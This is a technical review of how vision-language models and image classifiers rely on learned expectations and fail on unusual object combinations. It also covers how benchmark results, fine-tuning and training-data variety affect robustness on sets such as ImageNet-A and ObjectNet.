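Models also differ in what they expect. When Ma and colleagues compared six of them, agreement was below 80%. They therefore ask every model each question twice, first without the picture, when it has to guess, and then with it. Let b be the answer without the picture, v the answer with it and a the correct answer. The prior adherence rate is

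PAR = (number of questions with b ≠ a and v = b) / (number of questions with b ≠ a)

If a model guesses 40 of 1,000 questions correctly without the picture, those 40 are excluded. If it then repeats its wrong guess with the picture on 240 of the other 960, its prior adherence rate is 25%.

The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three were available by May 2026, and later models may do better. With the picture, GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the counted questions correctly, so it chose a new wrong answer on about 4%. Nearly nine in ten of its errors repeated the guess it had made without the picture, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Some repeated answers may not come from the text, though, because a wrong option that seems plausible without the picture may also seem plausible with it.

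The rate depends heavily on the subject. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.1% for questions about physical properties and 35.2% for questions about science and mathematics. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most leading models answered 114.

### Do larger models rely less on expectations?

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that prior adherence improves with scale, although they state that it does not. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of the six families they tested. The numbers in brackets are billions of weights.

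| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 51.5% (2) | 30.0% (38) |
| InternVL3 | 62.8% (2) | 37.0% (78) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% (3) | 37.0% (72) |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.4% (2) | 42.7% (8) |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.6% (2) | 39.3% (27) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72.1% (0.5) | 59.5% (72) |

The rate fell at 14 of the 15 steps from one model to the next larger one. The exception is a rise from 36.80% to 36.95% between the two largest InternVL3 models. The paper also mentions categories in which larger models have no consistent advantage, but in its detailed results the rate falls at every step in all six categories and all six families.

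These detailed results do not quite fit the overall ones. The InternVL3 rate falls in every category but rises overall, which can't happen when the two models answer almost the same questions. GPT-5.5's six category figures average 19%, but its overall figure is 26%. That gap could partly come from categories of different sizes, but the paper doesn't explain it. The exact figures are uncertain, although both sets show the same trend.

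A finer measure gives the paper's claim some support. For models whose probabilities are available, Ma and colleagues calculate how much the picture changes the log-odds of the correct answer. A rise from 2% to 90%, for example, is a change of 6.1. The average change increases with model size in every family. However, the share of questions on which the picture has little effect does not shrink to match, and in some families it grows. Larger models may thus respond more strongly to most pictures but still respond little to some.

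Vo and colleagues found that larger models gave the usual answer more often on the altered subjects. Both tests included two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. From the smaller model to the larger, the share of usual answers on the altered subjects rose from 53% to 68%, while prior adherence on the rare scenes fell from 55% to 37%. The contrast may arise because the tests require different skills. A model that can describe a square watermelon has already detected its odd shape, but a fifth leg is easy to miss without careful counting. A small model with weak learned associations also makes more varied mistakes, so fewer of its wrong answers match the usual one. The smaller Qwen model was only slightly more accurate on the altered subjects, at 16.6% compared with 13.9% for the larger one.

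### Instructions, reasoning and worked examples

Telling a model to look carefully helps only a little. When Vo and colleagues told the five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, average accuracy on the altered subjects rose by 1.9 points. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7 points. On ViSiP-Bench, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to focus on the picture lowered its prior adherence from 42.7% to 40.6%.

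Asking the same model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51.3% to 43.1% and raised its prior adherence to 47.7%. On ORIC, it lowered the model's score from 79.6 to 78.5. One possible reason is that the model predicts each step from the text it has already written, so mentioning the usual answer early can make it more likely to repeat that answer.

Models trained to reason at length before answering sometimes do better. On the altered chessboards, the three reasoning models scored between 27% and 44%, while the other two models scored below 10%. Across a selection of the altered subjects, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause the decline, since models may write more about the hardest questions.

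Worked examples have a larger effect. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues showed models up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers before asking about a new picture. The models had to count legs, name colours, name the shapes of traffic signs, and describe the direction or relative position of objects. Where possible, the examples contained equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures and a balanced mix of answers.

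With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The smaller version, with 32 billion weights, gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. A model that had only learned to give unusual answers would have lost far more on the ordinary pictures. The smaller version showed some sign of this in counting, where it gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones.

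Wang and colleagues then tested whether the animal's identity was causing the errors. They identified the patches whose vectors corresponded to the animal's name, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them while it produced its answer. When the prompt included no worked examples, this raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches helped less, so the animal's identity probably caused some of the errors.

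The examples did not reliably teach a missing skill. Accuracy at counting 8 to 16 plain shapes rose for some numbers and fell for others.

Vo and colleagues had less success with worked examples in 2025. They showed o4-mini one animal with four legs and one with five, each with a caption giving the number, and its accuracy on altered animals rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Some of its answers contradicted the captions. The same two examples raised GPT-4.1 from 9.5% to 25.3%, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 60.8%. The two studies used different models and different numbers of examples, so their results do not conflict. In both, someone had to know in advance what kind of unusual image the model would see, and a person who photographs a banana on a motorbike will rarely have 16 suitable examples.

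### Fine-tuning on unusual cases

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of new examples, so users don't have to supply examples with their questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions built the same way as ORIC's but from different photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for being correct and one for having the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above average more likely.

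The model's score on ORIC rose from 79.6 to 82.8, mostly because it correctly rejected more absent objects (89.8%, up from 84.7%). The share of present objects that it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, so this kind of training may do more to stop models from reporting absent objects than to help them find present ones. The improvement carried over to 200 questions from AMBER, a test of objects, their properties and their relations, where the score rose from 87.5 to 90.5. On 200 questions about optical illusions and figures, the score hardly changed.

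Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on sentences alone. They first found familiar generalizations for which the model, choosing among ten answers without a picture, put more than 90% of its probability on one answer. Another language model then wrote 20 true descriptions of rare exceptions to each generalization. Training on these sentences lowered prior adherence on ViSiP-Bench from 42.7% to 35.1%, and the model did about as well as before on four general tests. Because the training used no pictures, the result supports the view that the problem comes partly from what the model learned from text. But the researchers appear to have built the benchmark from the same generalizations, so the improvement on unrelated subjects could be smaller.

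Another method penalised answers that the model favoured without a picture. It lowered prior adherence further, to 32.1%, but the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about pictures from many academic subjects, fell from 55.9 to 41.9. Expected answers are usually right, so discouraging them in general makes the model less accurate.

Training a model to locate things helped most with the extra legs. The two Molmo models can mark each item they count with a point on the picture. When they did, they counted the legs of altered animals correctly 83% and 90% of the time, compared with an average of 2.1% for the five larger commercial models. But across all the altered subjects, they marked points for only about half of the questions. They did so more often when told "Count the legs of this animal" than when asked "How many legs does this animal have?"

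## Whether varied training data teaches combinations never seen

Fine-tuning and worked examples help with kinds of unusual image that someone has foreseen. A more general solution would be training data so varied that a model can recognise objects in settings where it has never seen them. Whether this works depends on whether the model memorises a large number of combinations or learns objects and settings separately and combines them to interpret a new picture.

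### More combinations than photographs

A list of 1,000 objects and 365 types of scene gives 365,000 object-scene pairs. The same objects can form over 166 million groups of three, not counting differences in weather or in how the objects are arranged.

Suppose that one in every 50 million images shows a banana on a motorbike, and that one in 1,000 of those was taken in snow. Both figures are invented. The expected number of examples in a training set is its size multiplied by the frequency.

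| Training images | Banana on a motorbike | Banana on a motorbike in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (ImageNet's size) | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 400 million | 8 | 0.008 |
| 5 billion | 100 | 0.1 |

The smallest set has about a 1 in 40 chance of containing even one banana on a motorbike. The largest contains such pictures, though they are uncommon. Larger collections therefore cover more unusual combinations, but there are always rarer ones. Together, these can still make up a measurable share of images. If 100 million different combinations each appear once in 50 billion images, one image in 500 shows one of them.

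In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) looked for such gaps in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They made a grid of nouns and adjectives and marked the pairs that occurred together in captions. Most of the grid was empty, and plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appeared rarely or never. Captions mention only some of what a picture shows, so the images probably cover more pairs than the grid shows.

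### Memorising pairs or learning their parts

A model that learned every pair of object and scene as a separate pattern would need 365,000 patterns. If it learned the parts, 1,000 objects and 365 scenes would be enough, or 1,365 in all. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what a network's features must look like for this to succeed. In their account, an image's feature vector is a sum with one term for each part:

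x = u(object) + u(setting)

Suppose a helmet in a kitchen has the features (1, 1), a banana in a kitchen (5, 1) and a helmet on a motorbike (1, 4). Replacing the helmet with a banana adds (4, 0), so a banana on a motorbike must have the features (5, 4), even if the network has never seen one. The last layer, trained on the three familiar pairs, tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between bananas and helmets. In this example, that boundary is where the first feature equals 3. The new picture's first feature is 5, so the network labels it "banana".

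However, features that add up are not enough. Suppose that moving from the kitchen to the motorbike adds (−3, 3) instead of (0, 3). A helmet on a motorbike then has the features (−2, 4) and a banana on a motorbike has (2, 4). The three familiar pairs still put the boundary at 3 on the first feature, so the banana is labeled "helmet". This happens because the motorbike changes the feature that distinguishes helmets from bananas. To avoid this, the change of setting must be orthogonal to the change of object, which means that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. They sum to zero for the original shift (4 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0) but to −12 for the new one.

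Uselis and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary when each part can take two values and the last layer must pass a strict test. Whichever permitted selection of combinations the layer is trained on, it must label all the others correctly and give the same probabilities. An ordinary classifier could do well on most new pairs without passing this test.

Existing models match this pattern only partly. In CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family, adding up the parts accounted for about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models that matched the pattern more closely were better at recognising the parts of unseen combinations, although this is only a correlation.

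### The same number of images, spread more widely

An experiment can test whether variety itself makes a network learn parts by changing the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed. *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports one on convolutional networks. One of its datasets showed five car models in computer-generated streets, from five ranges of viewing angle, which makes 25 combinations. The researchers kept five of these for testing, chosen so that each model and each range appeared once. They trained networks on some of the other 20, always with 3,400 images in total, so the number of images per combination fell from 340 with 10 combinations to 170 with 20.

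The researchers repeated the test with 70,000 photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions, and with 54,000 images of handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes. Every network started from random weights and had to classify both the object and its viewpoint, position or size.

On all these datasets, training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on held-out combinations. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the network had to learn more combinations from the same number of images. Accuracy on held-out combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the angles closest to those in the test and added ever more distant ones, so the gain did not come only from a wider selection including closer angles.

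The researchers also compared two designs. In the shared design, one network learned both tasks and split only at the end, while in the separate design each task had its own network. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate one did far better on new ones. A separate pair with an eighth as many neurons still beat a widened shared network, so size does not explain the difference. A classifier that only names objects already resembles one half of the separate design, so the comparison matters more for models that must also report the setting.

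Their explanation concerns individual neurons, the units that each compute one feature. A neuron helps with a new combination if it responds strongly to one car model and does so from every angle. For each neuron, they took its average response to each combination, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

selectivity S = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

specialisation = √(S × I)

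Here a is the neuron's average response to its preferred car model, b is its average response to the other models, and the highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred model across angles. Suppose a neuron's response to a Ford Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1 and averages 0.9, while its response to other models averages 0.1. Its selectivity, invariance and specialisation are all 0.8. Another neuron has the same average response to other models but responds to the Thunderbird mainly from the front, so its response to that car ranges from 0.2 to 1 and averages 0.6. Its selectivity is still 0.71, but its invariance is 0.2 and its specialisation only 0.38. That neuron would help little in recognising a Thunderbird from an unfamiliar side.

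Neurons for viewpoint get a score in the same way, with the roles reversed. Typical scores rose with the number of training combinations and, like accuracy, were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. This fits the idea that variety makes networks learn parts, but something else could have raised both the scores and the accuracy. In *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?* (Zewe, 2022), the study's senior author, Xavier Boix, concludes that datasets need careful design and that collecting a lot of raw data is not enough.

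### How much variety is enough

Uselis and colleagues (2025) varied both the amount of data and the number of combinations, using properties such as the colour and identity of a digit. When each property had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, a ResNet-50 was almost perfect on those six. On the other three, its accuracy at naming coloured digits dropped by about 78%. Often, one property carried over well to new combinations and the other carried over badly.

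With four times as many images, performance still dropped by 60% to 80%. The test's design helps explain this, because each value appeared in only one training combination. If every 3 is red and no other digit is, a model cannot learn to separate digit from colour by seeing more such images, just as it could not learn to separate shape from position by seeing more stars and moons in the same positions.

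Accuracy on new combinations rose as the networks trained on more of the possible pairs. Networks that had seen fewer than about 10% of the pairs did no better than chance on new ones. Between 25% and 75%, they reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and above 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. In the middle range, a new last layer trained on all the combinations could identify each property almost perfectly. The features therefore already contained the information, but not in a form that let a last layer trained on some pairs work on the rest. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best point in training.

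If a network represents each image as the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the setting, it needs very few training combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two settings per object and two objects per setting are enough for a last layer to label all the other combinations correctly, provided the vectors are sufficiently independent. For 1,000 objects and 1,000 settings, that means 2,000 pairs out of a million. The difficulty is getting a network to learn such features.

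The share of combinations a model must train on before it can handle unseen ones differs between experiments. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators, which drew every held-out pair of colour and shape correctly after training on 75% of the pairs. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained CLIP-style models on artificial scenes with several objects, where a model must also track which properties belong to which object. With 125,000 possible objects, recognition of unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share in training rose from 30% to 40%. The required share was smaller when there were more possible objects, which is encouraging for real photographs because they have so many possible combinations, though 40% of 365,000 pairs would still be 146,000.

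Madan and colleagues, and Uselis and colleagues in 2025, made sure that every value appeared in the same number of training combinations. Web photographs cover combinations less evenly. A common object may appear in hundreds of settings and a rare one in only two or three, so the average share of pairs covered is a poor guide to the rare object's share.

### When a new combination still fails

Even a model with perfect information about the parts can fail to combine them. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about rendered scenes with three to six objects. One dataset had 192 possible objects, each with its own combination of shape, size and material, and the researchers reserved 20% of them for testing. They then roughly halved the number of objects allowed in training,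 and roughly halved it again, while keeping the number of training images at 40,000. With features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, accuracy on scenes of unseen objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% and then to 55.4%. Accuracy on familiar objects rose as the number of training objects fell, so an ordinary test set, which contains only familiar objects, would have shown an improvement.

For comparison, Kapl and colleagues replaced the images with exact lists of every object's properties. Even with these lists, the model that answered the questions did worse on new combinations when it had trained on fewer combinations. Part of the failure therefore came from how that model used correct information. Giving each object its own vector helped (by 12.3 points in one case) when the training data had little variety and the answering model was small, but a larger answering model trained on more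 varied data did better with ordinary features.

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to the banana on a motorbike. They trained two networks from scratch with labels, using an existing collection of rendered images showing 32 kinds of animal against 10 backgrounds. The table gives the two networks' results as a range.

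| What was new in the test | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of animal and background | about 100% | under 0.01% |
| The pairing of animal and surface texture | about 100% | 53–65% |
| The pairing of two animals | 100% | 96–98% |

An answer counted as correct only if every label for the picture was right, so a network that named the animals but missed the background got no credit. It may therefore have recognised some animals despite its near-zero score. New pairs of animals were much easier, probably because the animals never overlapped in the pictures, unlike a banana on a saddle, which hides part of the motorbike. Networks first trained on large image collections did much better with new backgrounds and textures.

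Brady and colleagues also improved accuracy without more data by training a decoder, a network that draws a picture from separate descriptions of its parts. To identify a new picture, a program adjusts the descriptions until the decoder's drawing matches the picture. The decoder can also draw new pairings of animal and background to train the recognising network, which is similar to pasting objects onto random backgrounds. Both techniques clearly raised accuracy on new backgrounds. According to the paper's theory, parts are easier to keep separate in a decoder than in an ordinary classifier, because the right constraint on a classifier depends on what the unseen images look like.

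Training on some unusual combinations can be worse than training on none. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs and on images in other styles. They tested whether a model that had seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats could recognise a sketch of a dog. The table shows accuracy on sketches of the tested classes.

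| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes as well | 44.3% |

Kempf and colleagues suspect that the models in the third row learned the shortcut of labelling sketches only as classes that had appeared as sketches in training. The gain in the fourth row supports this, although those sketches came from a different collection. By the same logic, a training set with many helmets and gloves on motorbikes, but no fruit on them, could strengthen the association that leads a classifier to mislabel the banana.

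The models reached 50.7% accuracy on quick line doodles of classes they had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% on doodles of other classes. They processed doodles with fewer of the neurons they used for other styles, so what they had learned about dogs from photographs helped little with a doodle of a dog.

The limit also applies to tasks other than naming objects. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a robot learned to pick up objects that each appeared in three of five regions during training. It succeeded in 44% of attempts when an object was in one of its three training regions and in none when it was in one of the other two. The robot had therefore trained on 60% of the object-region pairings. With that share of combinations in training, the networks of Uselis and colleagues could already handle most new ones.

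### What rendered objects can show about photographs

With rendered images, researchers know exactly which combinations a network has seen and can change one property at a time. Nobody has that control over millions of web photographs. Experiments with rendered images can therefore show that more varied training data helps even when the number of images stays the same, and that a network can classify familiar combinations perfectly yet fail on new ones.

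These experiments can't show what share of real combinations a training set must cover. A grid of five cars and five angles has 25 combinations, but nobody can list all the ways photographs differ. In a rendered test, a new combination is new in only one respect, whereas a real banana on a motorbike may be under a strap, in hard sunlight and partly out of the frame. Most of the networks in these experiments were small or had trained only on the test's own narrow range of images.

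Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, ran a comparable grid with real photographs, cutting out eight kinds of object and pasting them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of a group of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest combinations. On average, these classifiers were 51 percentage points less accurate on aeroplanes in front of buildings than on the same aeroplanes against plain grey, but only 4 points less accurate when the background was clouds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. The classifiers may have learned to recognise dogs with less reliance on their surroundings. But Li's scoring adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels for an object, and dogs have more than 100 labels for different breeds, so "dog" may also be a likely answer whenever a picture is unclear.

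Li then gave each object a different background, choosing the arrangement that was hardest overall, and tested it with new photographs on classifiers from the other half. Their average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random arrangements. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the difference. To limit the effect of pasting, Li included only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by at most 8 in 800 when each object was pasted back onto its own background. The test shows which pairs are hard for many classifiers, but not whether those pairs were missing from their training data.

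## What happened as training sets grew

Researchers can measure how accuracy changes as training sets grow by testing models on the same hard photographs, even though nobody can list every combination of object and setting in billions of web pictures. In 2019, standard classifiers correctly labeled 2% to 6% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, and ResNet-152 correctly labeled 29% of those in ObjectNet. The best models now get about 90% right on both.

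More varied training data is one possible reason for the rise in scores. But the models also became larger, and copies of the test photographs may have entered the training data. Better training methods may also have contributed, since they can raise scores even with the same training images.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The table gives the percentage of photographs each model labelled correctly. The first two rows come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). The others come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the model in the last row.

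| Model | Training pictures | Weights in image encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.2 million | under 0.1 billion | 77.2 | 36.6 | 4.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 400 million | 0.1 billion | 63.4 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| BASIC (2021) | 6.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 85.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| CoCa (2022) | 4.8 billion | 1.0 billion | 86.3 | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| LiT-22B (2023) | 15 billion | 21.7 billion | 85.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
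| EVA-18B+ (2024) | 2 billion | 17.5 billion | 83.9 | 83.6 | 88.9 |
| SigLIP2-g (2025) | 10 billion | 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | 5.4 billion | 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 88.2 | 92.6 |

In September 2026, *IronViT* compared several newer image encoders on ImageNet and four harder sets, including ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder and SigLIP2 still had the highest average scores among models that label pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

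The strongest models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but this does not mean that unusual pictures are easier for them to classify. ImageNet-A's 200 labels are harder to confuse than ImageNet's 1,000, and some of the ordinary photographs have wrong reference labels, which lowers the models' scores.

ObjectNet scores depend on which objects a test includes. Perception Encoder G scored 88.2% on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also covers, but 79.0% on all 313. Differences in scoring may explain why the ResNet-101 in the table did better than the larger ResNet-152 in the original ObjectNet study.

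In the table, the number of training pictures is a poor guide to accuracy. EVA-18B+ trained on 2 billion pictures and did better on both hard sets than BASIC, which trained on 6.6 billion. EVA-18B+ also has about seven times as many weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

### Effective robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an early sign that training on web pictures could change more than overall accuracy. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on batches of captioned pictures adjusts both encoders so that each picture's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the caption whose vector is most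 similar to the picture's.

The CLIP model in the table was 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 27 points more accurate on ImageNet-A and 7.5 points more accurate on ObjectNet. By contrast, classifiers trained on ImageNet that do worse on ordinary photographs usually do worse on unusual ones too.

Effective robustness measures how far a model departs from that pattern. Researchers plot the accuracy of baseline models on ordinary photographs against their accuracy on an unusual set and fit a line, f, through the points. A model's effective robustness is then

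E = accuracy on the unusual set − f(accuracy on ordinary photographs)

Suppose the line passes through one baseline model that scores 60% on ordinary photographs and 10% on unusual ones, and another that scores 80% and 40%. The line is then f(x) = 1.5x − 80. For a model that scores 70% on ordinary photographs, the line predicts 25% on unusual ones. If the model scores 37% instead, its effective robustness is 12 points. A model that scores 84% and 46% gets more unusual photographs right, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 46%.

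Mayilvahanan and colleagues report an example from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's objects. One of their CLIP models scored 68.3% on ordinary photographs. The baseline predicts that a model with that score will get about 14% on the sketches, but this one got 44.8%, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

Effective robustness can be misleading when models train on different sources. ImageNet classifiers have an advantage on ordinary ImageNet photographs because their training pictures come from the same source. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added the ImageNet training photographs to about 200 million web pictures, CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, while its accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed, from 44.8% to 44.0%. With the invented line above, its effective robustness on ObjectNet would have fallen by more than 10 points,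 even though it classified those photographs almost as well as before.

CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 is smaller on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A, but the ObjectNet result is better evidence of a general improvement. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so similar networks such as ResNet-101 score especially low on it.

### Whether captions or pictures made the difference

CLIP was trained on far more pictures than ImageNet classifiers were, and those pictures came from other sources. It also learned from captions, using a different training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They concluded that neither the number of pictures, the captions nor the training method could account for CLIP's large gains in robustness.

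Robustness depended mainly on the training distribution. It differed substantially between classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, and classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a large training set without paying people to label it.

Results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues also suggest that the choice of pictures matters more than their number. They compared two CLIP models of the same size, one trained by OpenAI on its own 400 million pictures and the other on the public collection LAION-400M. The two scored within half a point of each other on ordinary photographs and on ObjectNet, but on ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model scored 31.4% and the LAION model 21.6%.

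Removing duplicates and very similar pictures cut LAION-400M roughly in half without lowering accuracy on either hard set. The researchers then halved it again, keeping the 100 million pictures most similar to six test sets. A model trained on these scored 21.6% on ImageNet-A and 43.6% on ObjectNet, almost as much as one trained on the whole collection. A model trained on 100 million pictures chosen without using the test sets scored only 16.7% and 39.6%. The better selection relied on the test photographs, so an engineer could not use this method to choose pictures for an unseen test. But the result shows that most of the original 400 million pictures contributed little to these scores.

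This evidence doesn't prove that diversity is what matters, because training distributions also differ in how common each object is, how clear the pictures are and how well the captions describe them. Madan and colleagues found more direct evidence for diversity by varying the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed, but they used far smaller networks and datasets.

### Looking for copies of the test

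A model can also score well because it was trained on the test photographs or others much like them. This is a serious possibility for test sets collected from public websites, such as ImageNet-A, because programs that gather training pictures could find the same photographs. ObjectNet's photographs were new, so no copies were available before its release.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first searched for near copies, meaning pictures whose vectors in a CLIP model are almost identical. They then removed less obvious matches. For each test photograph, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar to the photograph than that one, so the web collection had no closer match than ImageNet did.

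They trained a new CLIP model on what was left. The original training set consisted of about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet's.

| Test set | Near copies in LAION-400M | Pictures deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

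The losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are too small to tell from chance. ObjectNet accuracy varied between 44.1% and 45.3% even when the deleted training pictures resembled other test sets instead. But LAION-400M contains many more sketches than ImageNet does, and deleting those closest to the test sketches clearly reduced accuracy on sketches. It still stayed far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet classifier.

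Having similar pictures in the training data generally helps. Accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate. Deleting tens of millions of the most similar pictures also lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random.

The test equalised only the closest match to each photograph. After the deletions, the web collection still had about 8 times as many fairly close matches for ImageNet-A as ImageNet had, and about 30 times as many for ObjectNet. A model might learn to recognise a banana in an odd place from many roughly similar pictures, none of them a near copy. That would be a benefit of broad data, but the model would not need to combine objects and settings it had only seen separately.

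The results apply to a collection of 400 million pictures and to a model that scores 23% on ImageNet-A. The newest models score about 90% after training on billions of pictures, some of them from private collections. Someone would have to repeat the search on those collections to rule out copies as a reason for the later gains.

### The same pictures with larger models

Model size can make a large difference to accuracy even when the training pictures stay the same. Bolya and colleagues trained three sizes of Perception Encoder on the same 5.4 billion captioned pictures. The image encoders had 0.1 billion, 0.3 billion and 1.9 billion weights. From smallest to largest, the models scored 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, and 71.9%, 84.7% and 88.2% on ObjectNet. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose much less, from 78.4% to 83.5% and then 85.4%.

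The larger Perception Encoders also received sharper images, which helps if an object is small. The smallest used images 224 pixels wide, and the largest used images 448 pixels wide. As a rough check on the effect of image size, raising the width for another model, EVA-18B, from 224 to 336 pixels added 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ObjectNet, far less than the difference between the two smaller Perception Encoders. But a small network may depend more on image size. The two smaller Perception Encoders also had extra training to imitate the largest one, which presumably narrowed the gap.

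Better training methods can raise accuracy even without a larger training set. Before building their final models, Bolya and colleagues changed the training procedure one step at a time, keeping the training set at 2.3 billion pictures and the amount of computing roughly constant. Five of the changes, including larger batches and higher resolution near the end of training, together added 2.1 points on ordinary photographs and 5.0 points to the average over six test sets, which included those photographs, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

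Another change, randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures and varying their brightness and colour, raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. This makes the training data more varied without anyone collecting more pictures, but it cannot place a banana on a motorbike if no picture shows one there.

The researchers also trained the largest model briefly on 22 million captioned videos. Its score rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 on ObjectNet, but only 0.2 on ordinary photographs. A video often shows one object from changing angles, which could explain the larger gains on the first two tests. The videos also came with carefully generated captions, so the gains may not come from the new views alone.

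Results on ViSiP-Bench were similar for models that answer in words. The larger models in each family mostly repeated fewer of their wrong guesses about rare scenes. But the effects of model size and data are hard to separate completely, because a small network may lack the capacity to learn from a very varied training set.

### Thirty-eight networks and tilted objects

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny found evidence for this link between size and data. They placed 17 detailed 3D models against either plain grey or photographs of the objects' usual surroundings, and rotated each model around one axis at a time. This produced 27,540 images of objects turned at least 11 degrees from upright. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so that errors would mostly come from the rotation.

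The 38 networks lost an average of 29.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with upright objects, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.3 million pictures did worst as a group. Those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better, and the best results came from networks first trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more.

The best network was a large EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures with the Noisy Student method. A smaller EfficientNet, with 66 million weights instead of 480 million, was trained the same way on the same pictures but did no better than many networks trained on much less data. More pictures helped substantially only when the network was large enough.

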